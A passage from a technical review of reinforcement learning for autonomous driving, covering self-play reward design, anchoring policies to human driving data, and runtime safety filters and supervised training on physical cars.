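The reward also has no term for giving way to pedestrians. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind a pedestrian as yielding, so by their count the policy yielded to walking pedestrians 85% of the time. But passing behind is safe only if the pedestrian keeps walking. In training, pedestrians always followed fixed paths, so the policy never encountered one who stopped halfway or turned back.

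The reward also does not penalise the car for leaving too small a gap until it collides. Of 56 failures reviewed in Waymax, 18% happened because the car drove too close to the road edge and hit it, 14% because its rear end swung into the edge as it turned away, and 13% because it left too little room when passing another vehicle.

The policy learned some rules without a specific reward for them. In 128 tests where the car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it failed to change lanes in time only once. For left turns, though, it usually changed lanes only one to three seconds before turning, which would alarm other drivers.

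### Giving way without a common rule

Sisask and colleagues also tested what happens when two cars approach an intersection or roundabout at the same time, one on the main road and one on a side road with a yield line. In 63 tests, the cars would have collided if both had held their speed. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way 59% of the time. With so few tests, that is consistent with each car being equally likely to give way. When they hid the yield lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one test.

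Self-play explains both the lack of collisions and the disregard for the line. Two cars at an intersection avoid a crash as long as both follow the same convention, and copies of one policy always share a convention. That convention might be that the car closer to the intersection goes first. The reward does not favour the convention in the traffic code over any other that works equally well.

The success of self-play in games may not carry over to driving. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* points out that most of those successes come from variants of zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and that driving probably isn't such a game. A strategy that is optimal against a perfect opponent in a two-player zero-sum game does at least as well against any other opponent. But a driving policy can be optimal among its copies and still do badly among people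 who follow a different convention.

Suppose the policy drives up the side road while a person is driving on the main road. In more than half of these encounters, a copy of the policy would have been expected to give way, but the person has priority and keeps going. The policy can still detect that the person's car isn't slowing down, and may brake in time. The 63 tests cannot show whether it would, because both cars ran the same policy.

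Tests with CARLA's scripted cars give some evidence of how policies trained against copies of themselves behave around other drivers. The Tartu policies got stuck in 17% of the scenarios. In some of these, the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle while another car was approaching, both cars braked, and neither moved again. Two of the Transformer's 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it did not give way at a four-way stop. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policies rely too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

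In data from the end of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one car with a collision weight below 0.1, so low that the car had almost no reason to avoid a crash. Only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. The other car's weight made little difference, so a car with a high weight was not much better at avoiding a careless one. Varied traffic alone evidently did not produce the defensive driver that Gigaflow's developers wanted.

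Views on this also differ outside Tartu. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies that maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. PlusAI (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, says that cooperative behaviour such as letting another vehicle merge "emerges on its own" in self-play. The Tartu tests partly support both views, since the cars cooperated but did so regardless of who had the right of way.

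### Why Gigaflow broke fewer rules

Gigaflow had almost no red-light violations in CARLA, although its reward for traffic lights is very similar to Tartu's. Its penalty for running a red light is lower relative to the reward for a waypoint. At the highest setting, the penalty equals the reward for one waypoint in Gigaflow and four in Tartu. Gigaflow's penalty for driving against a lane would not have made the oncoming-lane trick much less rewarding either. The reward alone therefore does not explain the Tartu violations. Sisask and colleagues note the contrast but do not explain it.

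The rewards for stop signs may have differed. The main text of the paper by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues lists a penalty for running stop signs, but the appendix describes a penalty only for crossing a stop line at a red light.

Gigaflow also trained its policy on variants of CARLA's own maps, which have roads like those in the test. The Tartu policies were never trained on such roads, and Sisask and colleagues suspect that this is why those policies sometimes stopped in the middle of tight turns.

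The most obvious difference between Gigaflow and the Tartu Transformer is the amount of training. Gigaflow's developers tested their policy at several stages of training on a blocked motorway where several lanes had to merge into one. After 10 billion steps, cars from the far lane still merged unreliably, and after 100 billion every car got through. The Tartu Transformer trained on 57 years of driving, which is about 6 billion steps of the same length, fewer than the 10 billion after which Gigaflow still merged unreliably.

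But the Tartu results do not clearly favour scale. The Deep Sets model trained on 11 times as much driving as the Transformer but scored 18 on the long routes, compared with the Transformer's 23. Sisask and colleagues also tried larger networks in preliminary experiments, but size made little difference. Their networks may have been too small to benefit from more driving, or their training runs too short for larger networks to help. The reward may also matter, since the benefit of larger batches in CaRL depended on it.

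It is also unclear how much of Gigaflow's success comes from self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy trained as the only learning car in its traffic with policies that also drove up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. The best self-play version scored about the same on average as the single car, despite training for twice as many updates. That version left out disturbances such as cars braking suddenly in front of the policy, and adding all of these disturbances back slightly lowered the average score. Practice with erratic drivers may still help, since these benchmarks may contain few of them.

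In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues describe an open-source version of Gigaflow that they say matches the original's benchmark results with one graphics processor instead of eight. Anyone with such a machine could train this version with the Tartu reward and count the violations, which would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of scale.

### More scale or more rules

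Sisask and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to train larger networks for longer. The other is to teach the policy the traffic code, either through additional rewards or by having it learn from human drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines learning from human drivers with self-play.

More scale should help with skills such as merging or judging gaps. It is less likely to teach the policy to obey a yield line, because a car driving among copies of itself loses nothing by ignoring the line. More training could even make the policy better at finding loopholes like the one at red lights.

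Explicit rules would address those failures, but someone has to define the rules. Sisask and colleagues suggest penalising cars that pass a waiting pedestrian or drive through an intersection while their light is red. The red-light rule would have to exempt a car that entered legally and is still turning left, or the policy might learn to stop in the middle of the intersection. They have not found a general rule for yielding. A program can easily detect a collision, but yielding is harder to detect because it depends on what each driver would otherwise have done.

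*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator from the company Applied Intuition that explicitly penalises each violation of the main traffic rules and can also stop or remove the offending vehicle. The simulator includes hazards that Gigaflow lacks, such as jaywalking pedestrians, crashed vehicles and construction zones. Wu and colleagues report the best scores of any fully learned policy on nuPlan and on InterPlan, a harder benchmark. Since nuPlan's scoring ignores red lights, the policy's score on it doesn't show whether the policy obeys them.

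*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simulator and trains the pedestrians and cyclists as well as the cars. It doubles a car's collision penalty when the car hits a pedestrian. The simulated pedestrians can wait at the kerb, give way or occasionally jaywalk, which makes their movements less predictable than the fixed paths in Tartu. But the pedestrians learn alongside the cars, so the two groups can again settle on conventions that people do not share.

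### From perfect information to the road

A more basic limitation, according to Sisask and colleagues, is that they trained their policies with perfect information about the surroundings. A perfect map is realistic for a car that only drives in Tartu, but perfect detection of other road users is not, because walls and parked vehicles hide some of them and sensors make mistakes. If a policy is always given the position of a cyclist behind a wall, training gives it no incentive to slow down at blind corners. Sisask and colleagues say future training must include hidden objects and detection errors.

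Gigaflow allows for some uncertainty by adding noise to the vehicle's own state and limiting how many vehicles the policy can see, but it does not model vehicles hidden behind others. *Pictura* (2026) points out that very few on-board sensors, if any, could supply the information that Gigaflow's cars act on.

Two recent projects give the policy images instead. *Pictura* draws the simulated scene as simple shapes from the driver's viewpoint. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) introduces Gigapixel, which also produces simplified images fast enough for self-play. Its premise is that a policy can learn to drive without photorealistic images. Images from the driver's viewpoint can leave out objects the driver couldn't see, but simple shapes still lack glare, rain and dirt on the lens.

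As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a road test of a policy trained by self-play. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and say that nobody can claim such policies work in the physical world until researchers have applied methods for transferring them from simulation. One of their examples is the work on Swift, whose developers used data from real flights to correct their simulator. A similar correction for city driving would need data on how people respond to the car.

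KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) mentions a research vehicle for real-world tests. KE:SAI is one of the groups behind OpenGigaflow, so it may be among the first to test self-play policies on a real vehicle. Sisask and colleagues still plan to drive in Tartu, but they think their policies currently collide and leave the road too often for real traffic.

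## Adding human driving data to reward maximisation

Designers can use human driving data to penalise a self-play policy for driving differently from people, instead of writing more of the traffic code into the reward. This penalty sets no limit on collisions or clearance. Designers who use it assume that a car is safer when other drivers can predict what it will do.

Predictability matters because drivers act on what they expect. If a car pulls out of a side street into a gap that other cars running the same policy would have widened, a driver on the main road who doesn't expect this may have only a second or two to brake.

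### Return minus a price for unfamiliar driving

In human-regularised self-play, designers first train an *anchor*, a policy that imitates recorded human driving. They then train another policy by self-play to maximise

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $\tau$ is the anchor, $o$ is what the car observes and $\lambda$ is a weight. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ:

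$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\ln\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}$$

It is zero when the two policies choose every action with the same probability. The average covers the situations that the new policy reaches, so the anchor still has influence after the car has strayed from any recorded path, though the anchor can only extrapolate there.

With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary self-play. As $\lambda$ grows, the reward matters less and the policy approaches a copy of the anchor. Between these extremes, $\lambda$ is a penalty weight like the one in the Lagrangian method, except that it stays fixed and applies to unfamiliar driving instead of danger.

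As the Tartu tests showed, the reward alone does not favour the traffic code over another convention that works equally well among copies of the same policy. If the anchor has learned to give way to the main road, the divergence term lowers the other convention's score, and even a small weight on that term can break the tie. The human data only has to select among conventions that already work, which may be why so little of it is needed.

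### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data this takes. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second scenes of recorded traffic. They trained their main anchor on 200 scenes, or 30 minutes of driving, which is 0.04% of the training set. They copied only the path of Waymo's own vehicle, which an expert human was driving, because they could not be sure how well the surrounding drivers drove.

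The policy then drove for about 63 years in self-play, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The weight was 0.075 throughout, and the paper reports no tests of other weights. The reward was 1 point for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. If a crash ends the trip, this reward passes Knox's preference test, but it still favours driving over staying parked whenever the car arrives more often than it crashes.

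In the test, each policy controlled one car in 10,000 scenes not used in training, while all other road users followed their recorded paths. A collision counts as "at fault" if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it. A "clean" trip reaches the destination without colliding or leaving the road. The last row shows SMART, a model trained only on human driving.

| Training | Human data | Clean trips | Any collision | At-fault collision | Left the road |
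|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-play | none | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 65.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

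Adding thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, more than the margins of error can explain. The share of clean trips hardly changed, however, because other failures became more common. Road departures more than doubled, and collisions not counted as the car's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%.

Some of the added failures may come from the simulator. Recorded cars never brake for the policy's car, so they can run into it from behind if it drives slowly. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' paths, rounding each movement to the nearest action available to the policy, the car left the road in 1.2% of scenes. A policy that imitates those paths may reproduce the same error. The fault rule also has a weakness, because it does not count a car as at fault when it cuts in sharply and gets hit from behind.

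When the policy was trained without human data, its at-fault collision rate was 1.5 percentage points higher among recorded human drivers than among copies of itself. Adding human data to the training reduced this difference to about 0.2 points, which is the best evidence that it makes the policy more compatible with human drivers.

However, recorded traffic is a poor substitute for people. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies against recorded traffic, without self-play. These policies had the lowest at-fault collision rates in recorded traffic (0.2–0.3%), but they did worse when driving among copies of themselves (0.8–1.2%). A low collision rate in recorded traffic can therefore come from training with traffic that never reacts.

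The advantage was also smaller in traffic that reacts. On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, adding 30 minutes of human data lowered the at-fault collision rate from 4.9% to 2.6% when the other cars replayed recorded driving. When they followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. With three hours of human data, the rate in IDM traffic was 3.6%, not clearly better than the 3.8% for pure self-play.

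The number of training maps mattered more than the human data. The policies above trained on maps from 50,000 recorded scenes. With only ten scenes, the at-fault rate in the difficult recorded traffic was 46.2% without human data and 34.6% with 30 minutes of it. The 50,000 scenes also supplied real starting positions and destinations for every road user. These contain a good deal of information about where people drive, but the 30-minute figure doesn't include them.

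### Slower cars and milder crashes

The anchored policy took an average of 64 steps, or 6.4 seconds, to finish a scene, compared with 38 steps for pure self-play. Pure self-play is faster because the reward for reaching the destination shrinks with time. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth 0.68 points after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. If the slow trip never crashes and any crash on the fast trip happens halfway and ends it, the fast trip has the higher expected return unless it crashes more than about 10% of the time. People do not drive as if they accepted that risk to save two or three seconds, so a policy anchored to their driving slows down.

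Slower driving probably also made the crashes milder. In 23.3% of pure self-play's at-fault collisions, the impact changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With the anchor the share was 2.0%. Applied to the number of at-fault collisions, these shares give about 50 such crashes in 10,000 scenes for pure self-play and about one with the anchor. (The average change of 2.10 m/s that Cornelisse and colleagues print for pure self-play can't be right if their breakdown by severity is, because the breakdown implies at least 2.5 m/s.)

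This is a safety benefit, but a more detailed reward may provide part of it without human data. The pure self-play policy had an unusually bare reward, with no penalty for speeding or harsh acceleration, whereas Gigaflow's reward has several such terms. Cornelisse and colleagues consider these terms laborious to design and brittle, and recording half an hour of driving is certainly less work. But their comparison does not show that anchoring a policy to human data is safer than designing its reward carefully.

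### A reference model that sees the whole scene

*SPACeR* replaces the small anchor with a large model trained on human driving. This reference model observes the entire scene, while each simulated car observes only its surroundings. The objective combines a reward for the task, a bonus for actions that are likely under the reference model, and a penalty for diverging from that model's probabilities.

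Most of the improvement came from the penalty. The bonus alone made the cars repeat the most common human action, so their driving lost variety. With the penalty in place, the cars drove realistically even when the designers removed the reward for reaching a destination.

The penalty in *SPACeR* is $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$, with the policy and the human model in the opposite order from Cornelisse's formula. The order affects which deviations from the human model receive a large penalty. The table applies both formulas to two invented policies, each choosing between two actions.

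| Behaviour of the policy | Cornelisse's order | SPACeR's order |
|---|---|---|
| Almost never does something that people do 5% of the time | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Half the time does something that people do once in a million | 0.69 | 6.2 |

If the 5% is a bad habit, such as speeding up at an amber light, Cornelisse's order discourages the policy from dropping it altogether. SPACeR's order lets the policy drop the habit at little cost and strongly discourages behaviour that people almost never show. It would just as readily let the policy drop a rare but useful human action, such as an emergency swerve. (The first row assumes that the policy takes the action once in 10,000 times.)

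Waymo's test of simulated traffic measures how closely simulated cars resemble recorded ones. *SPACeR* scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. When *SPACeR* used a much weaker reference model, which itself scored 0.64, its cars still scored 0.73. As with the 30-minute anchor, a rough model of human driving was enough to guide self-play.

This score measures likeness and can conflict with safety. *SPACeR* describes a simulated car that lost points for driving straight on, without touching the kerb, because the recorded driver had turned into a car park. When sensor errors make a recorded car appear to hit something, the score rewards policies that repeat the collision. In Cornelisse's tests, SMART had a better likeness score than the anchored policies but more collisions.

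*SPACeR* is designed to supply realistic traffic for testing other driving software, so its results are weak evidence of how safely it would drive a real car.

### Imitation first, reinforcement learning after

Both methods above start self-play from scratch and use human data as a guide. Another approach trains a policy by imitation and then improves it with reinforcement learning. A policy trained only by imitation is known to accumulate errors. If it drifts 20 centimetres from a recorded path, it is in a situation the recording does not cover, so its next action is likely to be a little worse.

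Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023) used reinforcement learning to make an imitation policy more robust in difficult scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues class it as a hybrid method that still learns mainly from large amounts of human driving. In their own work, an anchor trained on 30 hours of driving completed 66.6% of recorded-traffic scenes cleanly by itself, while a policy trained by self-play reinforcement learning with the same anchor completed 97.6%.

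Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, apply the two steps to moving a policy between cities. They write that companies currently collect human driving in each new city and retrain on it. Their alternative goes as follows:

1. Train a policy to imitate drivers in Boston.
2. Build a simulator from a map of Singapore, with its speed limits and typical traffic density.
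3. Continue training in that simulator by self-play, with 1 point for arriving and −0.75 for a collision or road departure.
4. Penalise divergence from the Boston policy, with a weight of 0.08.

The Boston policy reached its destination in only 42% of Singapore scenes. After self-play it succeeded in 87–94%, depending on the stage of training. Off-road failures fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and collision failures from 3.9% to 0.7%. The policy had to learn to drive on the left although its anchor came from a city that drives on the right, so the anchor's weight was low enough for the reward to override it.

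The policy trained by self-play in Singapore without the Boston policy reached its destination almost every time, but its speeds and accelerations were less like a person's. This matches Cornelisse's result, where the human data mainly changed how the car drove to its destination.

In the main tests, copies of the policy drove all the moving vehicles, so although the tests show that the policy could handle Singapore's roads, they do not show that it could share them with human drivers there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map contains little information about local driving customs, and they do not claim that the policy is ready for deployment.

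### The case for doing without demonstrations

Wu and colleagues, who developed TerraZero, argue against learning from recorded driving because most of it is routine, such as following a lane or waiting at a light, and the dangerous merges and near-misses that matter most are rare. A simulator can produce these rare events on demand. They train their policy on real maps without recorded driving, alongside scripted road users and copies of itself.

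On the nuPlan benchmark with reacting traffic, the planner scored 94.2, compared with 85.4 for the best planner trained purely by imitation. It had no at-fault collisions on about 99% of its trips. A version that simulates traffic also did well on Waymo's test of likeness to human driving. Wu and colleagues call it competitive with the strongest method that uses a human reference model. If they are right, even human-like driving may not require human data.

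*DriveZero*, from the carmaker Xiaomi, trains a policy that drives from camera images. A teacher policy first learns by reinforcement learning in simulated scenes, with exact information about its surroundings. The camera policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's paths. Neither policy imitates human drivers, but the teacher still gets some information about human driving, because its training uses goal points taken from the recorded car's later positions.

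The teacher scored 94.3 on the nuPlan test also used for TerraZero, or 94.5 when it compared several possible actions before each move. Xiaomi reports that the camera policy outscored the human driver on another benchmark, NAVSIM.

| | Human driver | DriveZero, with extra simulated training data |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 100 | 99.2 |
| Staying on drivable road | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
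| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Total | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The policy beat the human only on progress and was worse on all three safety measures. It also had an advantage on this benchmark, because it proposes 64 paths and picks one with a network trained to predict the benchmark's component scores. Other road users in the test do not react to the car, so the test can't detect a policy that relies on people to give way.

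The nuPlan scores are also too close together to settle the argument. A planner with hand-written rules scores 92.1. On the same test, the two companies report scores of 93.1 (*DriveZero*) and 90.6 (TerraZero) for the earlier policy CaRL. That 2.5-point difference, which may be due to the software that carries out the planned path, is larger than either company's lead over Gigaflow.

*DriveZero* acknowledges that nuPlan does not reward natural interaction, because the other cars follow IDM. The studies that support adding human data used different measures, as the table shows.

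| Work | Human driving used in training | Other cars in the main tests | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 10 minutes to 30 hours, for the anchor | Recorded | At-fault collisions |
| *SPACeR* | A large recorded dataset, through the reference model | Copies of the policy | Likeness to recorded driving |
| Wang and colleagues | Recordings from another city | Copies of the policy | Arrival and likeness |
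| *DriveZero* | Recorded scenes and goals, no imitation | Recorded or IDM | Combined driving score |
| Wu and colleagues | None | IDM | Combined driving score |

Both sides can therefore be right. Policies trained without demonstrations drive very well by nuPlan's standards, and anchoring a policy to human driving data brings it closer to human habits. Neither set of tests included people who could react to the policy and be surprised by it.

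### Reinforcement learning in a carmaker's system

In Xiaomi's report, *DriveZero*, the teacher is by default the only learning car in the simulator. However, *DriveZero* calls self-play "the configuration we use for real-world deployment", on the grounds that scripted and recorded traffic does not respond as real drivers do. Policies trained partly through self-play may therefore already be driving real cars on roads.

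Besides its reward, the benchmark version has fixed bounds that cap the teacher's acceleration at 4 m/s² and restrict how fast the acceleration and steering angle can change. It also has an optional search that simulates several actions for five steps and overrides the teacher's first choice if another scores clearly better. The bounds keep the commands physically reasonable, and the search may avoid some immediate dangers, but neither guarantees a minimum clearance.

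Such a car depends on its cameras, maps and any separate safety software as well as its learned policy, so a crash alone would not be evidence against reinforcement learning. Only an investigation could establish which part failed.

### What human driving cannot teach

Even a large dataset of human driving contains very few emergencies. Waymo's 500,000 training scenes total 1,250 hours, or about 50,000 km at an average of 40 km/h. American drivers have about one police-reported crash every 829,000 km, so the chance that the dataset includes even one is about 6%. The 30-minute sample covers about 20 km. An anchor trained on it can guide a policy in following a car or waiting for a gap, but the sample probably contains no examples of a driver recovering from a skid.

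Even with more recordings, the term that penalises divergence from human driving would not set a safety limit, because it is averaged over all situations. A policy can drive exactly like a person for an hour, do something reckless for one second and still have a low divergence. A designer who wants to cap the crash rate or keep the car at least half a metre from cyclists has to specify a separate constraint, which the objective could include alongside the divergence term.

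In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) address the shortage of recoveries by training a correction to a finished policy. They divide the situations the policy could face into three groups: those where it will stay safe if left alone, those where it will eventually crash but a different series of actions could bring it back to safety, and those where no series of actions can. The correction applies only in the second group and switches off once the original policy can stay safe on its own again, so normal driving is unchanged.

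In 1,708 simulated nuPlan scenes, the correction reduced safety incidents by 48%. Guan and Li prove that the method prevents collisions as long as every disturbance leaves the car in a safe or recoverable situation. The proof also assumes that the car's situation and action fully determine what happens next, which is rarely true around people. In practice, neural networks estimate which situations are recoverable, and the correction can start too late if an estimate is wrong.

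## Reinforcement learning on real cars under supervision

Guan and Li's correction overrides a driving policy only when a crash is otherwise likely, but they tested it only in simulation. On physical cars, researchers have used a person with a brake pedal, software that checks each command, or both for a similar purpose.

### A safety driver as the reward

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues trained what they describe as the first deep reinforcement-learning policy to drive a real car. Other researchers had taught a car in 2007 to follow a GPS track in an area without obstacles. Kendall's policy instead used a camera image, along with the car's speed and steering angle, to set the steering and a target speed.

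The car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy, drove on a 250-metre stretch of private road. An episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car went faster than 10 km/h. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, so the undiscounted return was roughly the distance travelled before the driver intervened. The reward had no term for the lane, the road edge or a collision.

The table gives the best result for each kind of policy. One learned policy used raw images, and the other used images that a second network had compressed to a short list of numbers.

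| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 299 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 196 m | 15 min | 0 |

The second learned policy drove the whole 250-metre road without help after less than 200 metres of practice. Simply driving straight ahead needed a takeover every 23 metres, so the policy had clearly learned to follow the lane. But 250 metres is very little evidence of safety. By the rule applied to Gigaflow's record, a run of that length without a takeover shows with 95% confidence only that the policy needs one less than once every 83 metres.

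The safety driver supplied most of what the reward left out. The driver decided what counted as a mistake, took over when the car left its lane and could not recover, and put it back in the lane for the next episode. The timing of the takeovers therefore set how close the car could get to the verge. A driver who waits until the wheels touch the verge teaches the policy that anything short of it is acceptable. In their simulator, Kendall and colleagues found that ending episodes conservatively produced a better policy.

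The driver could also cancel an episode, which restored the policy to its state before that episode. The driver usually did this because somebody else wanted to use the road. Cancelling was sensible because the policy had not caused the interruption, but it also meant that the policy learned nothing from encounters with other vehicles.

Kendall and colleagues point out that the training signal weakens as the policy improves. At 10 km/h, a policy that needs one takeover per 100 km would drive for ten hours between corrections. They expected that driving better than people would require a more effective reward and careful thought about safety.

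### Predict, test, replace

Software can do part of the safety driver's job. A runtime filter, or shield, repeats three steps each time the policy proposes a command:

1. Predict where the car and everything near it will be if the car carries out the command.
2. Test the predicted situation against a safety condition.
3. Pass the command on if the condition holds, and otherwise replace it.

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s (36 km/h), 15 metres behind a parked van. The filter runs every half second and uses an assumed braking rate of 6 m/s². Its safety condition is that the car can still stop before it reaches the van. Stopping from speed $v$ at braking rate $b$ takes $v^2/(2b)$ metres. The table shows the three steps applied to three possible commands.

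| Command for the next half second | Speed afterwards | Gap afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 11 m/s | 9.75 m | 10.1 m | Replace |
| Hold speed | 10 m/s | 10 m | 8.3 m | Pass |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 7 m/s | 10.75 m | 4.1 m | Pass |

If the policy proposes accelerating, the filter could substitute holding speed, the closest allowed command of the three. Half a second later, holding speed is no longer allowed, because the gap would shrink to 5 metres and the car would need 8.3 metres to stop. The filter then allows only braking, and the car stops 1.7 metres from the van.

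Accelerating would not have caused a collision within the half second, so a filter that checked only for collisions in that time would have allowed it. By the next check, even full braking would have come too late. The condition therefore has to guarantee that a safe command will still exist at the next step and every step after it. The check that He and colleagues ran on their robot's network did not require this.

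For a moving van or brakes that respond late, the filter can use a fuller formula, such as the one from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* turns the same idea into a condition on the command at each instant. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the situation $x$ that is zero or positive when the situation is safe and negative when it is not. Following Guerrier and colleagues, the filter allows a command $u$ only if

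$$\dot{h}(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the safety margin changes under that command. The function $\alpha$ is zero when the margin is zero and increases as the margin grows. The car may therefore reduce its margin quickly when the margin is large, but only more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once it reaches zero. A car that starts in a safe situation then stays safe, provided that a permitted command always exists and the model of the car is correct.

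For the car behind the van, the margin can be the gap minus the stopping distance, which is 15 − 8.3 = 6.7 metres. Commanding an acceleration $a$ changes it at a rate of $-v(1 + a/b)$, because the gap closes at speed $v$ and the stopping distance grows as the car speeds up. If $\alpha$ is simply the margin multiplied by 1 per second, the condition becomes

$$10\left(1 + \frac{a}{6}\right) \le 6.7$$

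and the car has to brake at 2 m/s² or more. If the multiplier is 2 per second, the policy may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² for the moment. At zero margin, both versions demand full braking. The multiplier therefore decides whether the filter slows the car early and gently or late and hard.

When the policy proposes a forbidden command, the filter usually picks the closest permitted one. For many vehicles, a computer can solve this small optimisation problem in real time. Finding a suitable $h$ is harder. Guerrier and colleagues say that designers often do not know how large the set of safe situations could be, and too small a set makes the filter block harmless commands.

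### Blocking turns that might end in a collision

Isele and colleagues applied a filter to the turn at an unsigned intersection described in the first section. The network could wait or set off at one of three accelerations. Five times a second, a program predicted where every other car would be if it held its speed, and drew a region around that position. The region allowed for a 2-metre detection error and grew the further ahead the program predicted, based on recorded prediction errors. The program then did the same for the policy's own car at each acceleration. If the car's region overlapped another car's before the end of the turn, the program blocked that acceleration.

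The simulator recorded no collisions during training. The filter set only a minimum margin, and the reward shaped what the policy did above it. One network, rewarded for keeping its distance, learned to wait a little longer than the filter required in light traffic but tended to go as soon as it was allowed in dense traffic. A controller that used a larger fixed margin and no learning did much worse. However, the network ran out of time more often as training went on.

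Isele and colleagues state plainly that their guarantee is weaker than some others, because they assume that other drivers follow a known distribution of behaviour and are not adversarial. They even assume that drivers act to protect themselves. Their own example shows how much depends on this. They bound the probability that a car leaves its predicted region by

$$\frac{1}{2k^2}$$

where $k$ is the size of the random error that this would take, in standard deviations. (The 2 in the denominator counts only errors in the dangerous direction, which is valid if errors in both directions are equally likely.) Suppose the region extends 15 metres beyond the expected position, the random error has a standard deviation of 3 metres, and a driver can shift the car by 8 metres through braking or accelerating. A driver who uses those 8 metres to avoid the conflict leaves the region only if the random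 error exceeds 23 metres, and the bound is 0.9%. If the driver moves 8 metres the wrong way, an error of 7 metres is enough, and the bound rises to 9%.

A distracted driver who speeds up at the wrong moment has the same effect as an adversarial one. The bound is also per car, so it rises with the amount of traffic.

Isele and colleagues then tested one network on an autonomous car with six laser scanners and three radars, at a T-junction in Mountain View, California. They do not report how many turns, takeovers or close passes occurred with the real car. The evidence that the filter prevented collisions therefore comes from the simulator, where the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model and braked for the car ahead.

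### A small car that learned on board

Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, used a filter to train a policy on a physical racing car, without any training in simulation. The car was a tenth of full size and drove at a constant 2 m/s. The policy received 20 laser distance readings and set only the steering angle.

Because the track was fixed, they could work out all the safe situations in advance:

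1. Divide the track into a grid of 40 cells per metre and the car's heading into 41 directions. At first, count every combination on the track as safe.
2. For each combination, predict where the car would be after each of nine steering angles.
3. Remove every combination from which all nine lead off the track or to a combination already removed.
4. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

The car can keep driving indefinitely from any of the remaining combinations without leaving the track. During training, the supervisor predicted which combination each steering command would lead to and checked whether it was on the list of these combinations. If it was not, a conventional controller steered the car back towards the centre of the track.

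The policy's only reward was a penalty of 1 point for each intervention, which also ended the episode. Kendall's safety driver had also ended the episode by taking over, but here a program detected the mistakes. Ending the episode also kept the learner from recording its own command with the result of the supervisor's command, which would have taught it the wrong effect for that command.

At first the supervisor intervened constantly, but after two laps, or about 800 steps, it rarely had to. Training took around ten minutes, including stops for the onboard computer to update the network, and the car never crashed.

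Evans and colleagues then removed the supervisor and compared the policy with one that had trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator.

| On the physical training track | Trained in simulation | Trained on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven in one lap | 65.7 m | 61.6 m |
| Lap time | 35.5 s | 32.5 s |
| Average steering angle | 0.22 rad | 0.06 rad |

The policy trained in simulation weaved along the track and often came close to the edge. Evans and colleagues attribute the better driving of the policy trained with the supervisor to avoiding the sim-to-real gap. This may explain part of the difference, but the two policies also had different rewards, and the one trained with the supervisor also steered much more smoothly in the simulator (0.03 radians compared with 0.30). Much of its advantage may therefore come from the supervisor and its penalty.

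Training with the supervisor also did not guarantee that a policy would be safe without it. In a separate set of simulated tests on one track, where the policies drove without the supervisor, those trained with it completed an average of 95% of their laps, compared with 70% for those trained without it. The supervisor would have prevented the crashes in the other 5% of laps, as long as its model of the car was accurate.

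Nothing else moved on the track, and the supervisor had an exact map. On a street, a supervisor cannot determine in advance which situations are safe, because that depends on what other road users do.

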